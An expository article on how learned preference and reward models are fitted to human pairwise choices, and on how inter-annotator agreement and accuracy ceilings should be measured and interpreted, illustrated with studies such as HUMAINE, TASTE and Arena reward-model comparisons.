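# Agreement between learned preference models and human choices

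## Preference models, human choices and what agreement means

A preference model is a statistical model that learns from people's recorded choices to predict which of two options a person will choose. Statisticians have fitted such models since the 1950s. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use them to turn human judgements into a number that a computer can optimise. They usually use a reward model, which gives each response a single score and predicts that a person will choose the response with the higher score. Quite often, the person chooses the lower-scoring response. Whether the model is then wrong in any sense beyond mispredicting the choice is harder to settle, and depends partly on what "agreement with humans" means.

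### An example

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a conversation about dating from a widely used dataset made by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks a chatbot for things to do on a date, and the chatbot mentions films, parks, clubs, and games such as Scrabble and poker. The user replies that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In response A, the chatbot says it is an expert on board games and offers to design a custom one for the couple. In response B, it lists other activities, including dancing, hiking and cooking together. The person comparing the two responses chose A.

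Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.6 (invented for illustration). The model's ranking then differs from the person's choice. Yeh and colleagues, who reviewed part of the dataset by hand, classify the person's choice as a mistake and call B "clearly better", which agrees with the model's ranking.

That verdict is open to doubt because "any others" can mean other things to do or other board games. Yeh and colleagues remove this ambiguity when they discuss the case, wording the question as one about "other activities". *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, also describes an early Anthropic collection interface in which the person holding the conversation picks the response. If the same was true here, the chooser knew what "others" meant, while the reviewers had to guess.

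### From choices to scores

The method in its current form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which nobody could easily write a scoring rule, such as a backflip. So they showed contractors two video clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers recorded clear choices as given, counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, and left out pairs that the contractor could not compare.

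Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model at OpenAI. They hired about 40 annotators, people whose choices serve as data, to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one annotator each. A label in such a dataset is therefore usually one person's choice on one occasion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that annotators make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, so the labels are not ground truth as they are in a mathematical dataset.

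Some information about annotators' preferences is lost before fitting starts. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but the training step kept only which response they preferred. The interface also lacked a "both are bad" option. Yeh and colleagues point out that when both responses gave harmful advice, the annotator still had to pick one, and the dataset does not distinguish that pick from a considered one.

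The next step turns choices into scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. In the dating example the difference is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, so the model assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 0.23, to the choice the person made.

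Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all N pairs, of the negative log-probability of the recorded choice:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(chosen over rejected)

The pair above adds −log 0.23, about 1.46, to the loss. Had the person chosen B, it would have added only 0.26. For a single pair, the slope of the loss determines how strongly the label pushes the score difference, and its size is 1 − P(chosen over rejected). That is 0.77 for the label A, and it would have been 0.23 in the opposite direction for B. The label the model did not predict therefore pushes more than three times as hard as the one it did, whether the annotator noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues reduced the influence of unexpected labels by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random,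 since people make errors even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, no choice gets a predicted probability below 5%.

Adding the same number to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no zero point and a single score means nothing in isolation. Reward-modelling datasets also contain too few comparisons per response to estimate each score separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing language models. According to figures cited in the paper, Arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset typically takes part in one. A neural network therefore has to extract features from the response's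 text and use what it learned from other pairs to compute the score.

The formula also carries assumptions about people. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, every response has one fixed utility, and each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. People can therefore disagree, but only by varying around a shared value. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. A good fit is therefore no evidence that people differ from one another rather than that they are individually inconsistent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, treats the model as a local approximation to a complex process and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar.

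### What developers do with the scores

Preference models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Annotators preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Developers can also have a reward model rank several candidate responses and keep the best. Preference models are also used for evaluation. Arena ranks whole language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to votes, and Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena's annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026.

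A mismatch has practical consequences in all these uses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the better responses in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may give more weight to detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where they are irrelevant. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever scores well. In evaluation, the error may instead be in the human choice. Developers test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which it scores the human's choice higher. If the choice of A really was a slip, a reward model that correctly scores B higher is marked wrong.

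### Four meanings of agreement

"Agrees with humans" can mean that the model matches the choice one particular person made, which is what the training loss rewards when each pair has one label. It can also mean that the model matches the majority of some group. These differ when people disagree, which they often do. The annotators of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, which limits how well any single set of scores can predict all their choices. The majority also depends on who is in the group. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned their model to a small, mostly English-speaking group of contractors, who were not the users who had written the prompts.

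In the other two meanings, a model agrees with what the chooser would endorse on reflection, or it picks the option that in fact serves the chooser. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes the preferences that behaviour reveals from informed preferences, which a person would have if rational and well informed, and distinguishes both from the person's interests or well-being. Informed preferences and interests can also differ, because a well-informed person can still want something harmful. In recommender systems, the recorded choices are clicks, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values.

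Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured several of these quantities side by side. They had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot in ten scenarios. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the products' features only by asking. One group used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, given before anyone knew how the purchase turned out. This group's average rating of the service was 3.74 out of 5 at first and fell to 2.65 after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, was 0.64. Average utility was −0.16, on a scale where a product that fails the requirement counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable product as 1.

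The other group used a chatbot trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Its immediate rating was 3.69, practically the same as the first chatbot's, but its rating in hindsight was 3.71 and its utility 0.43. Immediate ratings alone would therefore have missed the difference between the two chatbots. A language model standing in for shoppers gave the feedback that trained them, so the study is poor evidence of how often ordinary human labels go wrong in this way. It does show that real people's immediate verdicts, later verdicts and interests can differ widely.

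In the dating example, the reward model matches the reviewers' judgement but not the person's choice. Nobody recorded whether the person would still choose A after a second look, or would have had a better evening with B.

### Five causes of a mismatch

*Model error* is a wrong prediction about a choice that the model had enough information to predict correctly. Perhaps varied lists were usually chosen in the training data, so the network scored B higher for being varied.

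*User error* is a choice the person would take back if someone pointed out the slip, misreading or false belief behind it. In Yeh and colleagues' interpretation, the person overlooked that A doesn't answer the question. The chatbot's claim of expertise may have contributed to this oversight. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a text's assertiveness skews annotators' perception of its factual error rate.

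*Inconsistency* means that the same person would choose differently on another occasion, or after an irrelevant change in wording or order. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish two sources. People may form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If they pick A in 75% of contexts, their choices still express a weak preference for A. Or they may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. The person in the dating example may have found both responses acceptable and might pick B tomorrow.

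*Atypical behaviour* is a choice that involves no mistake but differs from what most people, or the same person on other occasions, would choose. For example, most people might welcome a list of activities, while a particular couple loves board games. Such differences are common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreement between annotators partly to the length and format they like, their personal taste, and their views on when a chatbot should refuse a request.

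A *choice on semantic patterns* depends on what the options mean or are about, while the model scores other features. If the user was asking for more board games, A is on topic and B is not, and a reward model that scores variety, detail and tone will not capture the reason for the choice. Such cases are hard to distinguish from model error, since a better network might learn to detect the topic from the same data.

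All five accounts fit the same record, in which A has a tick and B does not. More labels of the same type would be of limited help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that any number of anonymous forced choices can show the overall lean towards one option but not what produces it. An even split on a pair could come from people who each choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference and answer because the interface requires it. The dataset holds only one choice for the dating conversation, so it can't show even whether people would split.

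## How agreement is measured and how high it can go

A reward model that matches 68% of human choices might be mediocre, or it might be close to the best that any model could do on those pairs. To find out, researchers need more than one label per pair, because the limit depends on how often people disagree. The choice of statistic also matters, since one set of votes discussed below gives an agreement of 58% or 74% depending on whose choices are compared.

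### The main statistics

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a model's choices match people's labels, and random guessing would score about 50%. Raw inter-annotator agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same option. For larger groups, researchers average over all possible pairs of annotators. If four of five people choose A, six of the ten pairs of annotators agree, so raw agreement on that comparison is 60%.

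Two people flipping coins would still agree half the time. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes several ways to correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is computed from how often each annotator uses each label. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators by pooling their label frequencies. If annotators choose the left and right response equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' annotators would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

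Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave benchmark questions a yes-or-no label. For one language, pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of the questions on average, yet Fleiss's kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply chance agreement of about 85%, which happens when roughly 92% of the labels are the same. Preference data can have this problem too, if the label records which of two chatbots won and one of them nearly always wins. A low kappa then doesn't mean that the choices are hard to predict.

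Leave-one-out agreement measures how well the other annotators' choices predict one person's choice. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) had 100 people choose which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Ten people saw each set of sentences. The researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority of the other nine, and used the result as a lower bound on what an ideal model could achieve, because the majority of nine people sometimes chooses the sentence that is less popular in the wider population.

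The upper bound counts the person's own vote when determining the majority. It differs most from leave-one-out agreement when ten people split 5–5. The nine people other than the one left out then favor the opposite choice 5–4, so leave-one-out agreement on that pair is zero. Agreement is 50% when the person's own vote is included.

### Ties and majority votes

The way researchers count ties can change all these numbers. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. One never calls a tie, while the other calls 25 ties and agrees with the first on 60 of the remaining 75 pairs. Raw agreement is 60% if a tie counts as a third answer, 72.5% if it earns half a point, and 80% if the tied pairs are dropped. Kappa is 0.36 with ties as a third answer and 0.60 without them, if both annotators otherwise choose A and B equally often. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so it would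 miss all 25 ties if they counted as answers.

Annotators differ a lot in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The study suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality.

Models can produce ties as well. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked vision-language models which of two graphic designs was better, showing each pair in both orders. If a model switched to the other design when the order changed, they scored its answer as a tie worth half a point. Models switched on 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model, and counting these as ties pulled every model's accuracy towards 50%.

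Comparing a model with a majority vote instead of one person's choice can raise its agreement score, even though the model is the same. Suppose that on every pair 70% of people prefer one option, and a model always picks that option. It matches a random person 70% of the time, the majority of three people 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84% of the time, because a larger panel is more likely to side with the popular option. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for brain recordings, where the best possible score against an average of n trials approaches 1 as n grows.

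Two random people from the same population agree on 58% of pairs, while the model agrees with a panel on 84%. Much of this gap comes from scoring the model against a panel and the humans against each other, so it isn't good evidence that the model is far better than a human at the task.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a model can't agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that inter-annotator agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. A more recent example is *UrbanAlign* (2026), which predicts which of two city images people will judge safer, livelier or more boring. To estimate the "human ceiling", the study split the voters on each pair into two random groups and compared the groups' majority choices. For safety,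 the ceiling was 81.6% and the model scored 81.8%, which the paper describes as "suggesting the category is fully solved within the noise margin".

The assumption that annotator agreement is a ceiling on model performance affects what researchers do next. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe how a team in 2015 judged existing word-similarity datasets to be exhausted because models had reached the agreement rate. The team then paid for new annotations. If agreement isn't a ceiling, the team could still have used the old data to tell better models from worse ones.

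A short calculation shows that it isn't one. Take a single pair and let q be the share of people who choose the more popular option, so that q lies between ½ and 1. Two random people agree if both choose the popular option or both choose the other one:

a = q² + (1 − q)²

A predictor that names the popular option matches a random person with probability q. Without knowing who is choosing, no predictor can do better. The gap between the two is

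q − a = (1 − q)(2q − 1)

A predictor that always picks the more popular option matches a person's choice at least as often as another person does. If q is the share of people who prefer that option, the two rates are equal only when everyone agrees (q = 1) or people split evenly (q = ½). At q = 0.8, for example, two people agree 68% of the time and the predictor is right 80% of the time. The gap arises because either person in a pair may depart from the popular choice, while the predictor never does.

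Across a dataset, then, the average ceiling is at least the average agreement. The two are equal only if every pair is either unanimous or a coin flip. For the other limit, solve the first equation for q:

q = ½ + √((a − ½)/2)

Plotted against a, this curve bends downwards. If some pairs are more contested than others, the average of q is therefore lower than it would be if all pairs had the same average agreement. The ceiling is highest when every pair is equally contested, which gives the bracket

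average a ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ + √((average a − ½)/2)

If two people agree on 70% of pairs, the best possible accuracy is between 70% and 81.6%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. It is 70% if people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). It is 81.6% if 81.6% of people choose the popular option on every pair. For the 72.6% agreement reported by Ouyang and colleagues, the same calculation gives a range of 72.6% to 83.6%.

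*UrbanAlign* included pairs with as few as two votes, and with two votes, each "majority" is a single person. If most pairs were like that and ties were rare, the ceiling would lie between 81.6% and 89.7%. The model's 81.8% might be the best possible, or it might be eight points short, so calling the problem "fully solved" is premature.

Richie and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulation. They created two artificial annotators who labelled each item 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depended on a single number x. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on these labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.16. Because the labels were balanced on average, these kappas correspond to roughly 67% and 58% agreement. The model's 67%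 falls inside the bracket for 58%, which runs from 58% to 70%.

The model exceeded the human rate because 1,000 noisy labels were enough for it to learn which label was more likely for each x, and it then gave that label every time. In further simulations, the annotators also used a second number that the model wasn't given. When this number mattered enough, the model fell below the human rate, so agreement between annotators isn't a floor on model accuracy either. It is still informative, because simulations with higher agreement also tended to have higher model accuracy. Richie and colleagues add that their first simulation could equally describe one person labelling the test items twice, so test–retest agreement is not a ceiling either.

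Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen in which 20 real systems across six papers outperformed inter-annotator agreement.

The bracket depends on people choosing independently. If annotators confer, or all consult the same chatbot, they will agree more often than fresh annotators would, and the calculated ceiling will be too high for predicting anyone else's choices. The bracket also depends on the assumptions that there are no ties, that the predictor has no information about who is choosing, and that the people in the agreement study come from the same population as those who made the test labels.

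More labels per pair can narrow the bracket. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, converted 71.7% agreement between people into a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9%. Like the upper end of the bracket, this conversion assumes that every item is equally noisy, but it is adapted to three possible labels. The study also tested the assumption. If every item were equally noisy, three annotators would all agree on about 59.2% of items, and they actually agreed on 59.0%.

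That check would not work with two options, because the share of pairs on which three people all agree is always (3a − 1)/2, whatever the mix of easy and contested pairs. Narrowing the bracket for ordinary preference data requires at least four labels per pair.

### Completeness

Once there is an estimate of the ceiling, it can be used to judge a model's accuracy. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a measure called completeness:

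completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a crude baseline, such as guessing. The irreducible error is the error that remains after the best possible prediction from the given inputs. A model that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as the inputs allow scores 1, even if it is often wrong.

In one application, 179 students had stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a standard account of how people value risks, predicted their answers with a mean squared error of 68.43, against 103.81 for predicting each lottery's expected value. The researchers estimated the irreducible error at 65.58 by predicting the average answer that other students had given to the same lottery, so the theory was 92% complete. Most of its remaining error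 came from differences between people's answers to the same lottery, which no formula based on the lottery alone could predict.

A small reduction in error can also be a larger share of the possible reduction than it seems. When people tried to imitate a series of coin flips, the best model for predicting the next flip reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.2492. But the best possible prediction from the previous flips had an error of 0.2441, so the model achieved 14% of the possible reduction.

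This method needs many answers to the same question, but reward-modelling datasets usually have one label per pair. If a separate study has measured agreement, the bracket at least gives a range for the ceiling. For example, a reward model might have 68% accuracy in a population where two people agree 70% of the time. Guessing has an error of 0.50 and the model has an error of 0.32, so the model has reduced the error by 0.18. If the ceiling is 70%, the largest possible reduction is 0.20 and the model is 90% complete. If the ceiling is 81.6%, the largest possible reduction is 0.316 and the model is 57% complete. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger network.

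### The ceilings computed for TASTE

Zhu and colleagues have enough labels per pair to measure agreement better. Their dataset contains professional designers' preferences between images from four image generators. The designers judged nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with five designers for each criterion and 4,320 pairs in total. All five agreed on 17.3% of the pairs, while they split 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

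The paper computes two ceilings from these shares. It describes one, 0.741, as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four. But the formula for each pair divides the number of votes on the larger side by five, which includes the designer's own vote. For a 3–2 split, this gives 0.6. Leaving out the designer's own vote would give an average of 0.3, because each of the three designers in the majority faces a 2–2 tie, worth half a point, and each of the two in the minority is outvoted 3–1 and scores zero.

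| Votes on a pair | Share of pairs | Raw agreement | True leave-one-out | Larger side ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average for the designers | | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.741 |
| Average for coin-flippers | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.688 |

The bottom row shows the problem most clearly: the published formula gives five people flipping coins a "ceiling" of 0.688, although nobody can predict a coin flip more than half the time. (The paper lists 0.625 for random raters in one place, but the probabilities in its appendix give 0.688.) The correction also makes the paper's own preference model look better. Its accuracy of 0.611 against the panel's majority is 13 points below the published figure, but about level with the true leave-one-out figure. The comparison isn't exact, since the model is compared with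 a majority of five and each designer with a majority of four.

The other ceiling, 0.767, assumes that an ideal predictor is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 splits and no better than chance on 3–2 splits. This method would also give 0.688 if the designers chose by flipping coins. Some 4–1 majorities arise by chance and can't be predicted, while many 3–2 splits favour the option that is more popular among designers generally.

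A better estimate starts from the raw agreement of 57.6%, which puts the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice between 57.6% and 69.5%. The frequency of 3–2 splits narrows this range because it indicates how much the popular share q varies between pairs. A pair splits 3–2 with probability 10q²(1 − q)². If all pairs were equally contested, about 45% would split 3–2, and if every pair were either unanimous or a coin flip, 53% would. The observed 46.6% is close to the first figure, and the agreement rate and the splits together allow a ceiling of about 63% to 69%. For predicting the majority of a five-person panel, the same calculation gives about 70% to 81%. Both published ceilings fall in this second range, but they are too high for predicting a single designer.

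*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines the same difficulty in a dataset of emotion labels with about 3.4 annotators per text. The exact ceiling is the average share of the most popular label, but small samples make people look more unanimous than they are. If three people each flip a coin, for example, the more common result averages 75% of the flips, even though heads and tails are equally likely. With seven emotion categories, estimates of the unavoidable error ranged from 26% without correction to 39% with a strong correction. The tested classifier had an error of 38.8%, so it could seem far from the ceiling or already at it, depending on the correction. After also allowing for careless labels, the paper claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. It recommends estimating the ceiling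 from one group of annotators and testing the model on another, because otherwise the ceiling partly reflects chance variation in the test labels.

The maximum agreement a reward model can reach may be lower still. In the design data, the majority sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles occurred on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random raters. Some probably arose by chance because there were only five voters. But if a cycle is real, a model that gives each image a single score must get at least one of the three pairs wrong, even with complete information about everyone's preferences.

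### Why a ceiling depends on the inputs

The ceiling on agreement depends on the questions, the people answering them, and the information the predictor has. Changing the questions alone can change it a lot. Fudenberg and colleagues predicted which of three actions people would choose the first time they played a simple game. The best possible accuracy was 59% on one set of games and 73% on another, where one action looked clearly best against an opponent playing at random. The same psychological model was 68% complete on the first set and 97% on the second.

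Adding information can raise the ceiling but not lower it. In the coin-flip study, the last three flips alone allowed 36% of the improvement possible with all seven, and the number of heads alone allowed 59%. For a reward model, the added information might be the earlier conversation, the order in which the responses appeared, or the identity of the person choosing.

Knowing who is choosing can matter most of all for a predictor's accuracy. If two equally large groups always choose opposite options, two random people agree half the time, and a predictor that doesn't know who is choosing can't beat 50%. A predictor that knows each person's group can reach 100% on the same choices.

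This also complicates the ceilings for the design data. Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 0.78 is suspect and probably means that test answers leaked into training. But the same five designers judged every prompt for a given criterion, and the model trained on their individual votes, so it could legitimately learn their stable tastes and predict their majority better than a new panel's.

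In the lottery study, Fudenberg and colleagues also tested how much knowing more about the chooser improves predictions. They sorted students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, then predicted how students they had held out would value the other 45. The irreducible error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Cumulative Prospect Theory, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 57.14. The tests with and without groups used somewhat different samples, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the theory fitted by group did better than the best possible prediction for a student whose group is unknown.

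## How often models match human choices

In recent studies that leave out ties, most predictors match between 55% and 75% of people's choices. Rates above 90% come mainly from curated benchmarks, which contain few pairs that people find hard to judge. Two rates are comparable only if similar people judged similar pairs. Few studies report how often people agreed with each other on the pairs they used.

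### The 66% limit in HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a continuing study by Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for researchers and AI developers and so stands to gain if models can't replace human judges. *The State of HUMAINE* covers the run through June 2026, in which 23,707 people from the general population of the UK and the US compared 51 language models. Each participant talked to two anonymous models about a topic of their choice, compared them on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity and trust, and picked an overall winner. The run produced 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

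Prolific tried to predict the winner from the two conversations. It measured features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, had a language model score the quality of the answers, and trained a predictor on the results. A second version predicted the four partial ratings first and then combined them. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Tuning, recalibration and dropping the noisiest rating each changed it by no more than half a percentage point. Accuracy was the same for people absent from the training data, so the predictor wasn't relying on patterns specific to individuals. Predictions from sentence embeddings, which convert a text into numbers that mostly reflect its topic, were only 59% accurate.

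Prolific then made three more serious attempts to get past 66%. First, it asked a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner, in some runs after showing it how the same participant had explained earlier choices. This changed accuracy by about a point. Second, it tried a statistical model that sorted people into hidden groups with different preferences, which brought no gain. Third, it showed a language model some conversations together with the participants' choices and asked it to explain them. Prolific drew new features from the explanations, such as whether a chatbot named its sources or committed to a recommendation. When a model scored these features without being shown the winner, adding them made prediction 1.4 points worse, because the explanations were rationalisations of choices already known.

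The features Prolific measured are only weakly related to the votes. The strongest in its main comparison is how well an answer achieves the user's goal. A one-standard-deviation advantage on that score multiplies the odds of winning by 1.49, raising an even chance to about 60%. Prolific also reports that the measured quality gap is more than twice as large when the winner is clear, and that most misses occur when the two models are close.

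The remaining 34% is not necessarily noise, because the choices might depend on something the predictors couldn't detect. People might also choose differently on another day, and Prolific has not yet run the repeat study that would help tell these possibilities apart. The 66% can't be compared with inter-annotator agreement either, because participants hold their own conversations and nobody else judges the same pair.

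Prolific doesn't report fine-tuning a language model on the votes themselves, which is how developers normally make a reward model. It found that several ways of describing a conversation lead to about the same accuracy, but all of them depend on hand-picked features, embeddings or the judgement of an existing language model.

### Whether one factor explains the limit

Prolific gives another argument that 66% is a natural limit. It found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five answers that each participant gave, meaning that people who preferred a model overall tended to prefer it on the other questions too. Prolific interprets this factor as one holistic judgement and treats its share of the variance as a ceiling on accuracy. It thinks the match between 65% and 66% is probably not a coincidence.

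The share of variance describes how a person's five answers relate to one another, whereas accuracy describes how well the conversations predict one of those answers. If participants flipped a coin to choose a model and named it in all five answers, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than half the time. If they instead always picked the model with the shorter responses as overall winner but answered the other four questions at random, the winner would be perfectly predictable, even though no single factor would explain much of the variance.

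The scales also have different starting points. If Prolific took the share from the first principal component, a common method, five unrelated answers would still give 20%, while guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The share would also depend on the length of the questionnaire. If every two answers had a correlation of 0.56, the share would be 65% for five questions, 78% for two and 61% for ten, but the overall winner would be no easier or harder to predict.

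Even if the factor did limit accuracy, the limit would be higher than 66%. When all five answers reflect the factor equally, each has a correlation of √0.65, or about 0.81, with it. For ratings that follow a bell curve, a predictor that knew the factor exactly would name the right winner with probability

½ + arcsin(0.81)/π ≈ 0.80

So the 65% figure gives no reason to think that prediction has to stop at 66%.

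### Two reward models on the same votes

A reward model trained on many similar votes can do better. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models on votes from Arena, a site where visitors compare language models. They used only pairs with a clear human winner. One model was Arena's own, an unpublished 32-billion-parameter model trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters.

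| Type of request | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| All pairs | 891 | 75.3% | 61.9% |

Arena's model matched visitors' choices 13 points more often than the public model did on the same pairs, which means that much of the public model's disagreement came from model error rather than from visitors being hard to predict. Arena's model has an advantage in both training data and size, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap. Several of the researchers work at Arena. Li and colleagues do not report how often visitors agree with each other. The samples are small, with a margin of error of about six points in maths and coding.

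Maths may score highest because one answer is often simply wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who made the public model, found a related difference when they compared ways of labelling data in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Trained annotators labelled pairs with the help of search engines and language models, and the team then relabelled the same pairs by other methods. Language models alone matched the original labels on 75% of objective pairs, such as those about facts or code, and on 63% of subjective pairs, a drop of 12 points. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%, a drop of 5 points.

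This suggests that the annotators shared standards for judging subjective pairs, and that the language models missed those standards. However, the standards came partly from the project, which gave annotators written criteria for each pair. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, and both practices probably raised agreement. When Liu and colleagues combined human curation with language models, the match rose to 93% and 84%, above the human-only figures, but these models could see the team's recorded labels on similar pairs.

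### Answers built on a person's own data

A person's choice should be harder to predict when it depends on their personal circumstances. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the person's life and preferences and another without them. The researchers showed participants pairs of answers that differed substantially from each other. After quality checks, 673 clear preferences and 148 ties remained, but the researchers tested their predictors only on the 291 pairs where the participant had called one answer "much better".

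Always choosing the answer written without the notes would have matched participants' choices 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, used as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to say which response is better), reached 58.1%, or 59.6% with a list of criteria. (The 59.6% figure is for the judge with the list in the paper's results table, but for the judge without the list in its introduction.) A pretrained reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reached 58.8% when given only the question and the answers. Adding the notes reduced its accuracy to 52.9%, because it chose the personalised answer in 81.1% of pairs, while participants did so in 45.0%.

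The researchers also fitted a small model to the participants' choices. A language model scored each pair on about a dozen features, and a logistic regression learned how much weight to give each feature. The fitted model was right 72.8% of the time on people whose choices it had not learned from. When it was fitted to all 291 pairs, the largest weights were for having more headings and being longer, followed by how relevant the notes were to the question. Leaving out the features about the use of personal notes reduced accuracy to 67.0%. The LLM judge with a list of criteria had reached only 59.6%, so weighing what matters to people as they do seems to be harder than naming it.

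The 72.8% figure comes from 291 pairs, so its margin of error is at least five percentage points. It is close to the 73.9% rate at which a few participants repeated their own strong preferences three days later, though test–retest agreement isn't an upper limit either. The 72.8% is also not evidence that the method is better than Prolific's, because HUMAINE counts every vote with a clear winner, however slight the preference, while the memory study counts only strong preferences.

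Results were weaker when annotators judged on behalf of someone else. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three annotators used profiles drawn from other people's conversations to rate how much they preferred a personalised answer to a generic one. On a scale from −1 to 1, reward models trained on the ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3, and the best LLM judge reached about 0.37. The annotators' correlation with each other was 0.325. If ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of this size mean that two raters order a random pair of items the same way about 60% of the time.

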